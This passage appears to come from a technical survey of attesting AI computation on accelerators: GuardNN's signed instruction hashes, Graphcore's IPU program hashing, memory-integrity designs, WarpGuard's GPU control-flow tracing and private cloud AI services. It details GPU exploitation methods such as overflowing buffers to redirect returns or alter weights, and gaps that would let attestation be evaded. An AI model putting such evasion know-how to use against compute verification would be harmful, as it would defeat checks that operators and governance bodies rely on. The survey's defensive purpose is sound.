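Honeycomb took 162 milliseconds to validate the 73 kernels of a program that trains a small language model, and training then ran at normal speed. Honeycomb still needs hardware support, because it requires AMD's SEV-SNP on the CPU and a trusted connection to the GPU. Its analysis guarantees only that kernels stay within their memory and follow valid jumps, so a kernel that computes the wrong answer inside its own region would pass.

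### What followed

NVIDIA had already announced confidential computing for the H100 when SAGE appeared at a conference in July 2023. Ivanov and colleagues proposed using both methods, so that customers would still have one if the other failed. The backup works only for properties that both methods check. If someone extracted an H100's attestation key, for instance, SAGE could still test the code but couldn't establish which device was running it.

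Later researchers have used timing to check other properties. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares side-channel signals from running kernels with reference patterns to detect tampering, and its hardware-assisted version slows programs by 4.6%. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, test whether a GPU's memory is free of other work. They fill 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, request a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. This delay is far larger than the one SAGE detects, but the test gives no evidence of which code is running. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators and give no error rates.

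Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use timing to identify the device, whereas SAGE assumes the device's identity. Their program measures how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy load on an RTX 5090, and it distinguished that GPU perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, and the paper relies on earlier research for telling apart two GPUs of the same model. A dishonest host could return a recorded pattern instead of a new measurement. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts and consider confidential-computing attestation stronger wherever the GPU supports it.

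## GuardNN and Graphcore's IPU: attesting the program of a neural network accelerator

A neural network accelerator can hash instructions as it executes them and sign the final hash after the run. A verifier who knows the expected instruction sequence can then check all of it by comparing one hash. SAGE checks a kernel just before it starts, which establishes which program the machine loaded (the third question). Hashing the instruction stream also partly establishes which instructions ran (the fourth).

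This would hardly be practical on an ordinary CPU, whose cores execute billions of small instructions per second in an order that depends on the data. Specialised accelerators, often called neural processing units (NPUs), need far fewer instructions because a single one can compute a whole layer of a network. A compiler usually fixes their order before the run. It uses the network's structure to decide when to compute each layer and where to store the result, so every input goes through the same steps.

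### GuardNN's trusted parts and instructions

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020; revised version presented at the Design Automation Conference, 2022) uses this regularity in a design that trusts only the accelerator chip. The chip contains the computing units, a small controller for the security instructions, engines that encrypt and check memory, a random number generator and a private key certified by the manufacturer. The host CPU and the accelerator's external memory (DRAM) are untrusted, so GuardNN, unlike NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, doesn't need a CPU TEE.

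The host still issues the accelerator's instructions, but it can't use them to extract secrets, because GuardNN has no instruction that outputs private data unencrypted. A dishonest host could issue the wrong instructions and corrupt the result, but only the user could decrypt it. The accelerator's timing and memory accesses also mustn't depend on the data, so GuardNN excludes networks that skip calculations for some inputs. It treats the network's structure as public.

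A run goes as follows:

1. The host uses the instruction GetPK to fetch the accelerator's public key and certificate, which the user checks.
2. With InitSession, the user and the accelerator agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The accelerator erases its old state and picks a new key for its memory. The user decides at this point whether to turn on integrity protection, which includes the hashing.
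3. SetWeight decrypts the weights with the session key, hashes them and stores them in DRAM, encrypted with the memory key.
4. SetInput does the same for the input.
5. For each layer, the host issues SetReadFID, which identifies the version of the data to read, and Forward, which computes the layer.
6. ExportOutput encrypts the result with the session key.
7. SignOutput signs four hashes with the accelerator's private key. They cover the weights, the input, the output, and the sequence of instructions with their operands (the values an instruction works with, such as memory addresses).

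Each layer takes two instructions, so a network with 20 layers needs only about 40 per input, plus a few to import and export data.

Only the accelerator has the signing key, so the signature can serve as proof to third parties, unlike the authentication tags on NVIDIA's encrypted channel. An outsider can also check which weights the accelerator used without seeing them. For example, the agency that scores grant proposals could publish the hash of its secret model in advance and later give each applicant a signature that contains the same hash.

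### A worked example with three instructions

A simple way to hash the sequence is a chain like the extend rule:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || instruction_i || operands_i)

Suppose a program has two Forward instructions, which use weights stored at addresses 20 and 30, and an ExportOutput, which reads the result from address 40. Forward has code 1 and ExportOutput has code 2. In a toy version, we can replace the hash with the rule

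new = (3 × old + 5 × code + address) mod 97

and start from zero. The first step gives 5 + 20 = 25. The second gives 75 + 5 + 30 = 110, which leaves 13 after division by 97. The third gives 39 + 10 + 40 = 89.

| What the host does | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program correctly | 25 | 13 | 89 |
| Drops the second layer | 25 | 28 | – |
| Swaps the two layers | 35 | 33 | 52 |
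| Changes address 30 to 31 | 25 | 14 | 92 |

Only the correct program ends at 89. The last row matters most in practice, because the host could change an address to direct the accelerator to the weights of a cheaper model.

A real accelerator would use a secure hash function such as SHA-256 instead of the toy rule. It must also give every field a fixed length, because otherwise instruction 1 with operand 23 and instruction 12 with operand 3 would both become the string 123.

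### How the verifier finds the expected value

To recompute the hash, the verifier compiles the network, lists the instructions and operands, and applies the hash-chaining rule. The result matches only if the host used the same list. In GuardNN the host plans the run, and two honest hosts might put the same weights at different addresses, which would produce different hashes.

The verifier can avoid this problem by prescribing the plan. Alternatively, the host can send a log of its instructions. The verifier replays the log as in measured boot, then checks that the instructions compute the announced network. This takes more work than comparing a reference value, but the verifier examines only dozens of instructions and doesn't repeat the billions of multiplications they trigger.

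Branches that depend on data make the check much harder. Many language models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the alternative blocks in each layer. If a model uses two of eight blocks in each of 32 layers, there are 28 possible choices per layer and about 2 × 10^46 possible paths per token. If the host issued different instructions for each choice, nobody could list all the valid hashes in advance. A log would show which path the accelerator took, but the verifier would have to run much of the model to confirm that the path was correct.

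Designers could avoid the branch by having the accelerator compute all eight blocks and discard six, but this would quadruple the work in those blocks. Control-flow attestation, which WarpGuard applies to GPU programs, instead records which branches the program takes. Loops are easier to handle when their length is visible in the result. For instance, a verifier who sees a 200-token answer knows how many times the main loop ran.

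### Why memory needs its own protection

SetWeight hashes the weights when they arrive, but the accelerator may use them for thousands of inputs. An attacker who can write to the DRAM could alter the weights after this, and the accelerator would run the correct instructions on the altered weights. The hashes of the original weights, the input and the instructions would all still match the expected values, and the verifier couldn't predict the hash of the output without running the network. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, point out that a root of trust has the same limitation when it authenticates a model only at loading.

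Encryption alone doesn't solve this problem. GuardNN encrypts each block of memory by the rule

encrypted data = data ⊕ AES(address || version number)

where AES uses the secret memory key and ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips in the decrypted data. For example, an 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which represents −123, so the attacker can damage the weight without knowing its value.

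The accelerator therefore stores an authentication code with each block and checks it when it reads the block back. It uses a secret key to calculate the code from the encrypted data, the address and the version number. Including the address lets the accelerator detect a block that an attacker has moved elsewhere. The version number increases with every write, so the accelerator can also detect an old block that an attacker has put back with its old code.

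CPUs normally keep a version number for every 64-byte block. The chip can't hold them all, so the CPU stores them in the same untrusted DRAM as the data, where they also need protection. The CPU arranges them in a tree of authentication codes and keeps only the root on the chip. According to Hua and colleagues, the 56-bit version numbers in Intel's original SGX add 11% to storage and memory traffic. Lee, Kim and colleagues report in *TNPU* that the tree's overhead limited SGX to 128 MB of protected memory, which is far too little for most models.

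An accelerator can work out many version numbers from its position in the program. GuardNN keeps one counter for inputs and another for the results it has written since the current input arrived. The third layer's output for the seventh input has version (7, 3). If an attacker replaces it with the same layer's output for the sixth input, the check fails because the old output's authentication code belongs to version (6, 3).

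When the accelerator reads data back, it takes the input number from its own counter, but the host supplies the layer number. If the third layer's output has replaced the first layer's at the same address, a dishonest host could restore the first layer's output and ask for version (7, 1), and the code would be valid. But the host has to make this request with SetReadFID, and the accelerator includes that instruction and its operand in the signed hash, so the verifier would notice the wrong layer number. GuardNN's memory protection and instruction hashing therefore depend on each other.

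### The cost of memory integrity

Hua and colleagues built their prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, by adding encryption to an open-source accelerator from Xilinx. Throughput fell by 0.27% on AlexNet, 0.53% on GoogleNet, 0.60% on VGG and 1.83% on ResNet, all image recognition networks. The prototype didn't check memory integrity. In simulations, integrity protection also slowed the accelerator very little, while a scheme designed for CPUs slowed it by about 30%.

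Other groups' simulations are less favourable. In *Seculator*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) found that GuardNN ran 44% slower than an unprotected chip, compared with 32% slower for CPU-style protection. They assumed one authentication code per 64 bytes and no cache for the codes, whereas GuardNN's designers used one code per 512 bytes. Shrivastava and Sarangi consider the larger blocks impractical because consecutive layers of a modern network read data in different orders.

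In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated MGX, a related design by the GuardNN team, on a model of Google's first TPU. The simulated TPU ran 10.9% slower with 64-byte blocks and 4.3% slower with 512-byte blocks. A slowdown between 4% and 11% seems more realistic for this kind of design than either 44% or almost nothing.

Most later designs try to reduce the traffic that version numbers and authentication codes cause:

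| Design | Where the version numbers come from | What an authentication code covers | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNPU | Software in a CPU enclave, one per tensor | One block | 22% slower in Shrivastava and Sarangi's test |
| Seculator | A small circuit in the accelerator | One layer | 16% faster than its closest competitor |
| SeDA | The accelerator's position in the program | One layer or the whole model | Less than 1% slower |
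| SILK | Records on the chip | A small group of values, plus a longer tag for a larger segment | 0.41% slower when reading weights |

These percentages come from different simulated chips and networks, so they don't give a fair ranking.

TNPU is for processors in phones and cars, where the CPU and the NPU share memory. It keeps one version number for each tensor (the array of numbers that a layer reads or writes) or part of a tensor. This made a single NPU 10.0% or 7.5% faster than tree-based protection, depending on the NPU's size. With three NPUs, the gains were 13.3% and 8.7%. Unlike GuardNN, TNPU requires a verifier to trust the CPU and the software in its enclave.

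Seculator also reduces the number of authentication codes by combining the codes of all blocks in a layer with XOR and storing only the result. This works because the next layer usually reads all the data anyway. However, XOR ignores order, so codes 5 and 9 combine to 12 whichever comes first. Xuan and colleagues show that if each code depended only on the encrypted data, an attacker could rearrange a layer's data without detection. SeDA includes each block's address, version, layer and position in its code, so moving a block changes its code.

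SeDA also chooses its block size to suit the way layers divide their data. According to *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), an extended account of the design, the block size is the largest that evenly divides both the shared and the separate parts of two overlapping pieces of data. For example, if one layer writes pieces of 12 values and the next reads pieces of 8, with an overlap of 4, the separate parts are 8 and 4 values long. Blocks of 4 values fit all three parts, so the accelerator never has to fetch extra data just to check a code. In tests on 13 networks, SeDA reduced the accelerator's speed by less than 1%, compared with 22% for SGX-style protection with 64-byte blocks.

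With one code per layer, however, the accelerator uses the data before it can finish checking it. SILK explicitly deals with this delay and extends protection to language models, covering the weights, the intermediate results and the key-value cache, which stores what the model has calculated about earlier tokens.

SILK hides its checks inside the data. Many models store each weight in four bits, so flipping the last bit changes the weight by one small step. SILK flips the last bits of a few weights in a group of 512 so that the group's last bits satisfy a secret 36-bit check. It then adjusts later weights to compensate for the error. Intermediate results often have a spare code. For example, an 8-bit number can use −128 as a second way to write zero, so each zero can hold one bit of the check.

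The accelerator may start calculating with a group of weights once that group and the next have passed their checks. No result leaves the chip until a 128-bit tag for the whole 8-kilobyte segment also matches. SILK added 0.41% to the running time when reading all the weights of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B at 4 bytes per clock cycle, compared with 1.95% for a scheme with separate codes. Its checking circuits take up about 28% more space. For the models with 4-bit weights, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) rose by less than 0.4% on average. SILK doesn't encrypt anything, so secret weights would need additional protection.

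### Graphcore's IPU: hashing the compiled program

Microsoft and Graphcore tested a different method on a real chip, Graphcore's GC200 IPU, to which they added experimental security circuits. Their design hashes the entire compiled program before it runs, instead of recording the instructions during the run (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*).

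The IPU suits this method because its compiler plans even more of the work than GuardNN's host does. The chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own memory, about 900 MB in total. The compiler assigns every core, memory area and data transfer in advance. While the cores compute, their code and data stay on the chip, where the host can't alter them, so the on-chip memory needs no version numbers. Authenticated encryption protects data that enters or leaves the chip.

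The root of trust is a separate security chip on the same board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). It generates its own device secret, so even the manufacturer never has a copy, and derives its attestation key much as Caliptra does. A training job with several participants runs as follows:

1. The model's developer compiles the training script into a program and a job manifest that contains the program's hash. Participants who don't trust the developer can compile the script themselves and check that they get the same manifest.
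2. The participants encrypt the program and the training data and upload them to the server.
3. The CCU locks the host out of the IPU's memory and configuration registers. It erases the memory and hashes the registers.
4. The CCU signs an attestation report. The participants check it and send their decryption keys.
5. The CCU installs a bootloader on every core, and each core loads its part of the program in pieces of up to 1 KB. The hardware authenticates each piece, and the bootloader checks that it has arrived in the right order.
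6. The cores hash the program they have loaded, and the CCU stops the job if the result differs from the manifest.

The report covers the configuration registers, the bootloader and the job manifest. It also identifies the participants, the supplier of each input and those who may receive the trained model. The report measures the program indirectly. It contains the hash of the manifest, the manifest contains the hash of the program, and the check in step 6 connects these hashes to the code on the cores.

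The prototype didn't implement step 6. The server's operator still couldn't change individual pieces of the program, because they don't have the developer's key. But a dishonest developer could upload a different program from the one in the manifest, and the other participants would send it their data. The published design prevents this, but the experiment doesn't show that the check works or how long it takes.

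Vaswani and colleagues trained three image recognition networks on one IPU. The times for the first two rows follow from their throughput figures.

| Network | Ordinary training | Protected training | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 58 s | 92 s | 34 s (58%) |
| ResNet-56 | 181 s | 207 s | 26 s (14%) |
| ResNet-110 | 1,089 s | 1,123 s | 34 s (3%) |

Nearly all of the extra time goes into setting up and closing the protected environment, and encryption during the run accounts for 4% of it. The extra time therefore hardly depends on the length of the job, and half a minute is negligible for a model that trains for weeks. The IPU ran below its normal clock speed, though, and the prototype could use only one of the board's two IPUs. A larger job would also need encrypted links between IPUs, which this generation lacks. Someone with physical access to the board could also intercept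 the keys on their way from the CCU to the IPU.

Hashing the program in advance avoids the problem with branches. A training program that stops once its error falls below a threshold has the same hash whether it runs for ten rounds or a hundred. But the report doesn't show which branch the program took or whether it finished. Graphcore's method therefore answers the third question, while GuardNN's signature also answers part of the fourth.

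GuardNN doesn't prevent an attacker who controls the CPU from altering the order of instructions, and Vaswani and colleagues argue that it therefore can't guarantee integrity. With integrity protection on, however, the verifier can detect the change afterwards from the signed hash. That may be enough for a user who can discard a bad result, but it would be too late for a car that has already acted on one.

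### What the signature proves

If the accelerator and its key are sound and its memory checks work, GuardNN's signature proves that a particular chip applied a specific sequence of instructions to weights and an input with known hashes and produced a specific output. The verifier still has to trust the hardware to carry out each instruction correctly. The Forward instruction, for example, is a single entry in the hash, but it triggers millions of smaller operations inside the chip that the hash does not record.

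The signature also doesn't show when the run took place. Hua and colleagues list only the four hashes as its contents, without a nonce, so an operator could present an old signature as new. This does little harm if the user only wants the correct output for a given input, but it matters if the operator has to prove what the chip is doing now. Adding a nonce to the signature would solve this.

Even a fresh signature covers only the run it describes. The operator could use the same chip for other work before or after that run and keep the signatures for that work secret. To rule this out, a verifier would need a record of everything the chip did, for example a counter that goes up with every session.

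As of late 2026, no large commercial accelerator is known to offer a signed hash of its instruction stream. NVIDIA's attestation reports cover firmware and configuration. Graphcore's extensions ran on a non-production board, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that turning them into a product would take significant work. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe commercial TEEs' protection of NPUs as coarse and static, with a performance loss of 10–20%.

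Hashing the commands that a CPU sends to a GPU would probably take little compute, because the commands are tiny compared with the data they process. Predicting the right hash would be harder. A busy language model server combines requests from many users into one batch and changes the batch as new requests arrive, so the commands that produce one customer's answer depend on what other customers ask at the same time. To reconstruct those commands, a verifier would need information about the other customers' requests too.

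## WarpGuard: attesting the path a GPU program takes

GuardNN can sign a single hash of its instructions because a neural network accelerator normally follows a fixed list. A GPU kernel has branches, loops and function calls, so its path can depend on the data, and a memory error may let an attacker redirect it. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues at NVIDIA and the universities of Oxford and Southampton published *WarpGuard* in July 2026. It records the kernel's path so that a verifier can compare it with the permitted ones. This is called control-flow attestation, and it addresses the fourth question, that of which instructions ran.

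### How an unmodified kernel can misbehave

When one function calls another, the program saves a return address, the point where execution resumes after the call. A GPU may keep this address in the thread's stack, a memory area that also holds the function's temporary data. If the function writes more data into an array than the array can hold, the excess can overwrite the return address, and the thread then resumes in the wrong place. A check before launch, such as SAGE's, can't detect this.

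*Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (Miele, 2015) showed that buffer overflows could redirect programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, by overwriting stored function addresses. Studies of older GPUs concluded that return addresses were much harder to reach, but *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that this no longer holds for the generations since 2017. These GPUs also let programs overwrite code and execute data, which modern CPUs normally forbid. An attacker could therefore misuse the kernel's own code or run new code.

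Guo and colleagues measured the possible damage by planting an overflow in a program that runs neural networks and using it to change weights. Changing a tenth of the weights in the first layer of an image recognition network lowered its accuracy from 93.64% to 0.09%. They found no such error in the popular machine learning frameworks, though they cite a survey that found 13 overflows in 7 of 175 GPU programs. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert showed in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (2025) that an attacker who can exploit a suitable error can perform any computation by reusing code that NVIDIA supplies with every CUDA program. Nobody knows how common exploitable errors are in AI software.

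### C-FLAT: one hash for a whole path

A control-flow graph maps the paths a program may take. It divides the program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a jump in the middle. An edge connects two blocks if the program may go directly from the first to the second. Redirecting a return address usually makes the program take a path that isn't in the graph.

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, turned this idea into an attestation method for small embedded devices. Each time the program jumps, a protected component updates a running hash,

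H_i = H(H_(i−1), N_i)

where N_i identifies the block that has just run. At the end, the component signs the result together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier has already calculated the hash of every permitted path.

Suppose a program runs block A, then either B (for administrators) or C (for everyone else), and finally D. It has two valid paths, ABD and ACD. If an attacker makes the program jump from C to B, the hash matches neither path. The attacker could instead change the variable that records whether the user is an administrator. The program then takes the valid path ABD, but the verifier can tell from the hash that the administrator's branch ran, which is suspicious if no administrator was logged in.

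Loops multiply the number of valid hashes. A loop that runs ten times and chooses between two branches each time has 2^10 = 1,024 possible paths. C-FLAT hashes each iteration separately and reports how often each path through the loop occurred, for instance seven times for one and three for the other. Ten iterations then have only 11 possible results, but the report no longer shows the order of the iterations. C-FLAT also matches each return with its call, because a function called from several places could otherwise return to the wrong one.

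Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a medical syringe pump's control program, which has 13,000 instructions. In one attack, they changed the variable that sets the amount of liquid. The program still followed a valid path, but C-FLAT detected the wrong dose from the number of loop iterations. Attestation added 1.2 seconds when dispensing half a millilitre, which is negligible next to the hour the pump needs. A GPU kernel may run thousands of threads and finish in a fraction of a millisecond, so the same method would be too slow for it.

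### One record for 32 threads

NVIDIA GPUs group threads into warps of 32 that normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard uses this grouping to reduce the number of records it needs. When a warp enters a basic block, only the lowest-numbered active thread writes a record for the whole warp.

Each record is 16 bytes long. One half identifies the block, with 32 bits for the function and 32 for the block's position in that function. The other half identifies the threads, with 16 bits for the multiprocessor, 16 for the warp and 32 for the active mask, in which each bit shows whether one thread is running.

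The mask matters when threads disagree at a branch. The GPU then runs one group while the others wait, and the groups usually reunite later. For example, 12 threads might take block B and the other 20 block C:

| Block | Active threads | Records with one per thread | Records in WarpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| D | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Total | | 96 | 4 |

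The verifier follows B's and C's groups separately, so a valid path in one can't hide an invalid path in the other. However, it doesn't check the edge into the first block of a new group or the edge where groups reunite. An attacker who diverted only some of a warp's threads might make the first wrong jump look like an ordinary split. The verifier would still check that the target block belongs to the kernel and that the group's next jumps are valid. Lindenmeier and colleagues don't test this case.

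WarpGuard also checks returns less strictly than C-FLAT. Its graph lets a function return to any of several listed places, without checking which of them made the call. An attacker could therefore send a return to the wrong caller without leaving the graph.

### Connecting the GPU's path to the CPU program

The program on the CPU decides which kernels to run, so a valid path inside each kernel does not prove that the right kernels ran. WarpGuard gives the example of a robot that has several neural networks for different tasks. If an attacker replaced the obstacle detector with another of the robot's own networks, every GPU thread could follow a valid path while the robot drove into a wall.

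WarpGuard intercepts each kernel launch and records a counter that increases with every launch, a hash of the kernel, the launch settings, and the call site, which is the place in the CPU program that launched the kernel. The settings give the number of thread blocks (groups of threads that the GPU schedules together) and the number of threads in each. For each call site, a policy lists the permitted kernel and settings. These policies join the CPU program's graph and the graphs of the individual kernels into one graph.

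The verifier makes three checks:

1. For each CPU thread, it checks that every recorded block is in the CPU program's graph and that an edge connects each block to the next.
2. For each launch, it looks up the policy for that place in the CPU program and compares the kernel's hash and the launch settings with it.
3. It uses the launch counter and the kernel's hash to find the right GPU records and graph, then checks the blocks and edges for each group of threads.

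Together, the checks cover five classes of violation:

| Class | What changes | Which check should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The path of the CPU program | 1 |
| B | The path inside a kernel | 3 |
| C | A kernel's code, before the launch | 2, because no approved kernel has this hash |
| D | Which approved kernel runs at a certain place | 2, because the policy lists another kernel |
| E | The number or grouping of threads | 2, because the settings differ |

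Class E is easy to overlook. Suppose a kernel adds 1,024 pairs of numbers, one pair per thread. If it starts with only 512 threads, half the sums are missing, even though the code is intact and each thread takes a valid path.

The Class D check works only if the two neural networks use different kernels. Two versions of a model with the same structure can run the same kernels with the same settings and differ only in their weights. WarpGuard doesn't record the weights or their location in memory, so it can't tell them apart. A verifier who needs to know which model ran would have to measure the weights separately, as GuardNN does.

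Lindenmeier and colleagues tested one attack, a Class B violation based on the work of Guo and colleagues. It redirected a return into a function that adds 10 to a value instead of the correct one, which adds 1. The destination block passed the check because it belonged to the kernel, but no edge led to it from the previous block, so the verifier detected the attack. For Classes C, D and E, the paper argues from the design and reports no experiment.

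### What tracing costs

The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded devices. It uses NVBit, an NVIDIA tool that inserts extra code into compiled GPU programs, and a similar tool called DynamoRIO for the CPU. WarpGuard can therefore trace closed-source software such as TensorRT, NVIDIA's library for running neural networks.

Lindenmeier and colleagues measured how much tracing slows programs at two levels of detail. Block-level tracing writes a record at every basic block of a kernel, while function-level tracing writes one only at the start of each function. The table shows how many times slower the programs became at each level.

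| Programs | Block-level tracing | Function-level tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight neural networks for image tasks | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a suite of GPU programs for servers (mean) | 39.3 times | 26.7 times |

The overhead is higher than the paper's description of it as moderate suggests. With block-level tracing, the image classifier ResNet-50 still handles 20.5 queries per second, which is enough for some robots, but the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny handles only 0.22, compared with about 26 normally. Function-level tracing is much more practical but gives weaker evidence. If an attacker redirects a return into the middle of a function, function-level tracing writes no record at that point.

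The SPECaccel means exaggerate the slowdown for long jobs. Inserting the tracing code into the kernels of one program took 63.7 seconds, although the program normally runs in 0.56 seconds. For another program, which normally takes 17.8 seconds and launches the same kernel a thousand times, the insertion took only 0.7 seconds and the whole run was 2.4 times slower. In these tests, inserting code that did nothing slowed the programs almost as much as full tracing, so most of the overhead comes from the tools rather than from WarpGuard's records.

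At its normal speed, YOLOv3-Tiny would generate records faster than the Jetson's CPU could forward or check them. It would produce at least 500 MB of records per second, four times what a gigabit network connection can carry. Each launch generates 1.2 million 16-byte records, or 19.2 MB. A network that enlarges images generates 3.2 million per launch, or 51.2 MB, while the other six need between 27 and 672 KB.

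### Traces or a single hash

WarpGuard sends the full trace of the path instead of a hash, although a hash would take up only a few dozen bytes however long the kernel ran. Lindenmeier and colleagues give three reasons. The GPU's multiprocessors would have to calculate the hash, which slowed the prototype too much. The verifier often can't calculate the valid hashes in advance, because different inputs lead to different paths. Finally, a wrong hash shows that something went wrong but not where, and with a hash the verifier can't check a long-running kernel until it finishes.

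Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, reach a similar conclusion for small CPUs. A verifier with only a hash must try possible paths until one matches, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches. An attack makes the search harder, because the path it took isn't in the program's control-flow graph. With a full trace, the verifier can follow the program step by step and identify the exact jump that went wrong.

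*OAT* (2018) combines the two methods. It records branches and indirect calls in full but folds all returns into one hash, so the verifier can reconstruct the path and then check the returns together. This saves space, but Caulfield and colleagues point out that the verifier can't identify which return an attacker corrupted.

On a GPU, the order in which warps run can vary between two untampered runs of the same program. A single hash over all records would change with that order, so each warp would need its own hash.

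Full traces can also reveal secret data, because the branches a program takes can depend on that data. *HPCCFA* (2026), a control-flow attestation design for CPUs, therefore runs both the program and its checker in enclaves and lets only the checker read the trace. WarpGuard can reduce this problem by running its verifier in a protected part of the same device, but a remote verifier would receive the whole trace.

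### Gaps in the prototype

WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. This makes sense for a robot whose owner fears manipulated sensor data. WarpGuard wouldn't help the company with the rented server, because the GPU itself signs nothing and an administrator who controls the operating system could forge all the records. Convincing a remote verifier would require at least a measured boot of the operating system and a signed report of the result.

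The prototype automates only part of the verification. It collects CPU traces but doesn't check them, and someone has to compare the launch records with the policies by hand. It also can't handle kernels generated at runtime, which PyTorch sometimes produces, because WarpGuard needs each kernel's graph in advance.

The kernel hash is also weak because the prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function that isn't designed for security. An attacker can work backwards through its steps, as in the toy example of the extend rule, and look for altered code with the same hash. Replacing FNV-1a with SHA-256 would solve this and add little computation, because the prototype hashes each kernel once and stores the result.

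The paper contradicts itself on a more basic question, whether the hash covers operands (here, registers, constants and addresses). It describes both the design and the prototype as hashing each instruction's position and opcode (the part that specifies the operation), but in its security analysis it claims that the hash covers all instruction bytes.

Operands make up most of an instruction on NVIDIA's Turing GPUs. According to Roels and colleagues, they take up ten of its 16 bytes, while the opcode takes up 12 bits. NVBit has a function that returns the opcode as text, and in the examples in eunomia-bpf's *NVBit Tutorial*, this text contains no registers or constants. The two descriptions of the calculation agree with each other, so the prototype probably leaves operands out.

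In that case, an attacker could change a kernel to add 10 instead of 1 without changing its hash. The path would also stay the same, so none of the three checks would detect the change. The hash would also miss changes to the 23 bits that control scheduling. *Dissecting an Unexplored SASS Control-Code Field* (2026) explains that some of these bits set how many cycles the GPU waits before a warp's next instruction, and too short a wait could make that instruction use an old value. Hashing all 16 bytes would catch both kinds of change.

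The evidence is also vulnerable to tampering. The GPU writes its records to memory that the kernel being checked can access, so a hijacked kernel could alter them before the CPU reads them. Smaller buffers leave less time for tampering but require more frequent transfers. The software that collects the records also runs in the same process as the CPU program it monitors, even though the design assumes that an attacker may take over that program.

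WarpGuard doesn't address injected code, which wouldn't contain the tracing instructions, or attacks that change only data. Lindenmeier and colleagues write that they know of no practical data-only attack inside a GPU, but *Gerrymandering the Warp* (2026), published a month earlier, is about such attacks on CUDA programs. If a redirected kernel changes a model's weights, that launch leaves an invalid trace, but later launches take valid paths and give wrong answers. The operator must therefore reload the model after an alarm.

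### Preventing redirection and tracing it in hardware

An operator who only wants to stop attacks doesn't need a full trace. *CuSafe* detects memory errors and slowed 44 test programs by 13% on average. Igor Santos-Grueiro's system, also called *WarpGuard*, appeared a month before NVIDIA's. It checks return addresses and other jump targets just before the GPU uses them, and stops the program if a target isn't permitted. It protects only the jumps for which it can work out the valid targets, and it also trusts the driver and the CPU program. Lindenmeier and colleagues write that they know of no such mechanism for GPUs, but Santos-Grueiro's earlier paper describes one. Neither *CuSafe* nor Santos-Grueiro's system gives a remote verifier evidence of the path a kernel took.

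Lindenmeier and colleagues propose that GPUs prevent programs from executing memory they can write to, as CPUs do, which would stop code injection. They also propose that a future GPU could include a circuit that hashes the path, or write the trace directly to protected CPU memory. Intel and ARM processors already have tracing hardware, with reported overheads below 5%, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent on its GPUs.

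A hashing circuit is plausible, since *LO-FAT* (2017) hashed the path of a program on a small CPU without slowing it down. It would solve the speed problem, but a verifier would still have to know the valid hashes and still couldn't locate a fault. A GPU could avoid both problems by combining the circuit with an ordinary trace, which could stay in unprotected memory, as the log in measured boot does.

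## Private AI services: how users' devices check the servers

Apple, Meta and Google have built attestation into AI services for the public. When a task needs a model too large for a phone, the phone checks which software a server runs before sending it the request. The services are Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute.

End-to-end encryption keeps chat messages secret from the company that carries them, but it can't by itself keep AI requests secret from the provider, because the server has to read a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the original design, gives two reasons why a promise of privacy isn't enough. A new software version might accidentally log users' data without outsiders noticing, and administrators usually have emergency access to everything on a server. All three companies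 say they have removed this access. The evidence in these services addresses the first three questions, which concern the device, the firmware and the program the server loaded.

### One request in WhatsApp

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last revised in October 2026, describes the exchange in detail. The service runs in CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread messages:

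1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is an authorised WhatsApp client without identifying the user. It connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides its IP address from Meta.
2. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a CVM. The phone sends this CVM a nonce.
3. The CVM generates a new key pair. AMD's security processor signs a report with the CVM's measurement and hashes that cover the nonce and the new public key.
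4. The phone follows the certificates to AMD's root key, a copy of which is built into the app. It checks the nonce, the public key and the version of AMD's firmware.
5. The phone checks that the software is in a log of approved versions kept by the internet company Cloudflare, and that no entry has expired or been revoked.
6. The phone encrypts the messages so that only this CVM can read them. The CVM passes the request to other CVMs that run the models, after checking their evidence too.
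7. The CVM encrypts the summary for the phone, and the servers discard the messages.

The CVM checks the GPU's report while booting and shuts down if the check fails. The phone never receives the report, but it can rely on this check because the CVM's measurement includes the checking software.

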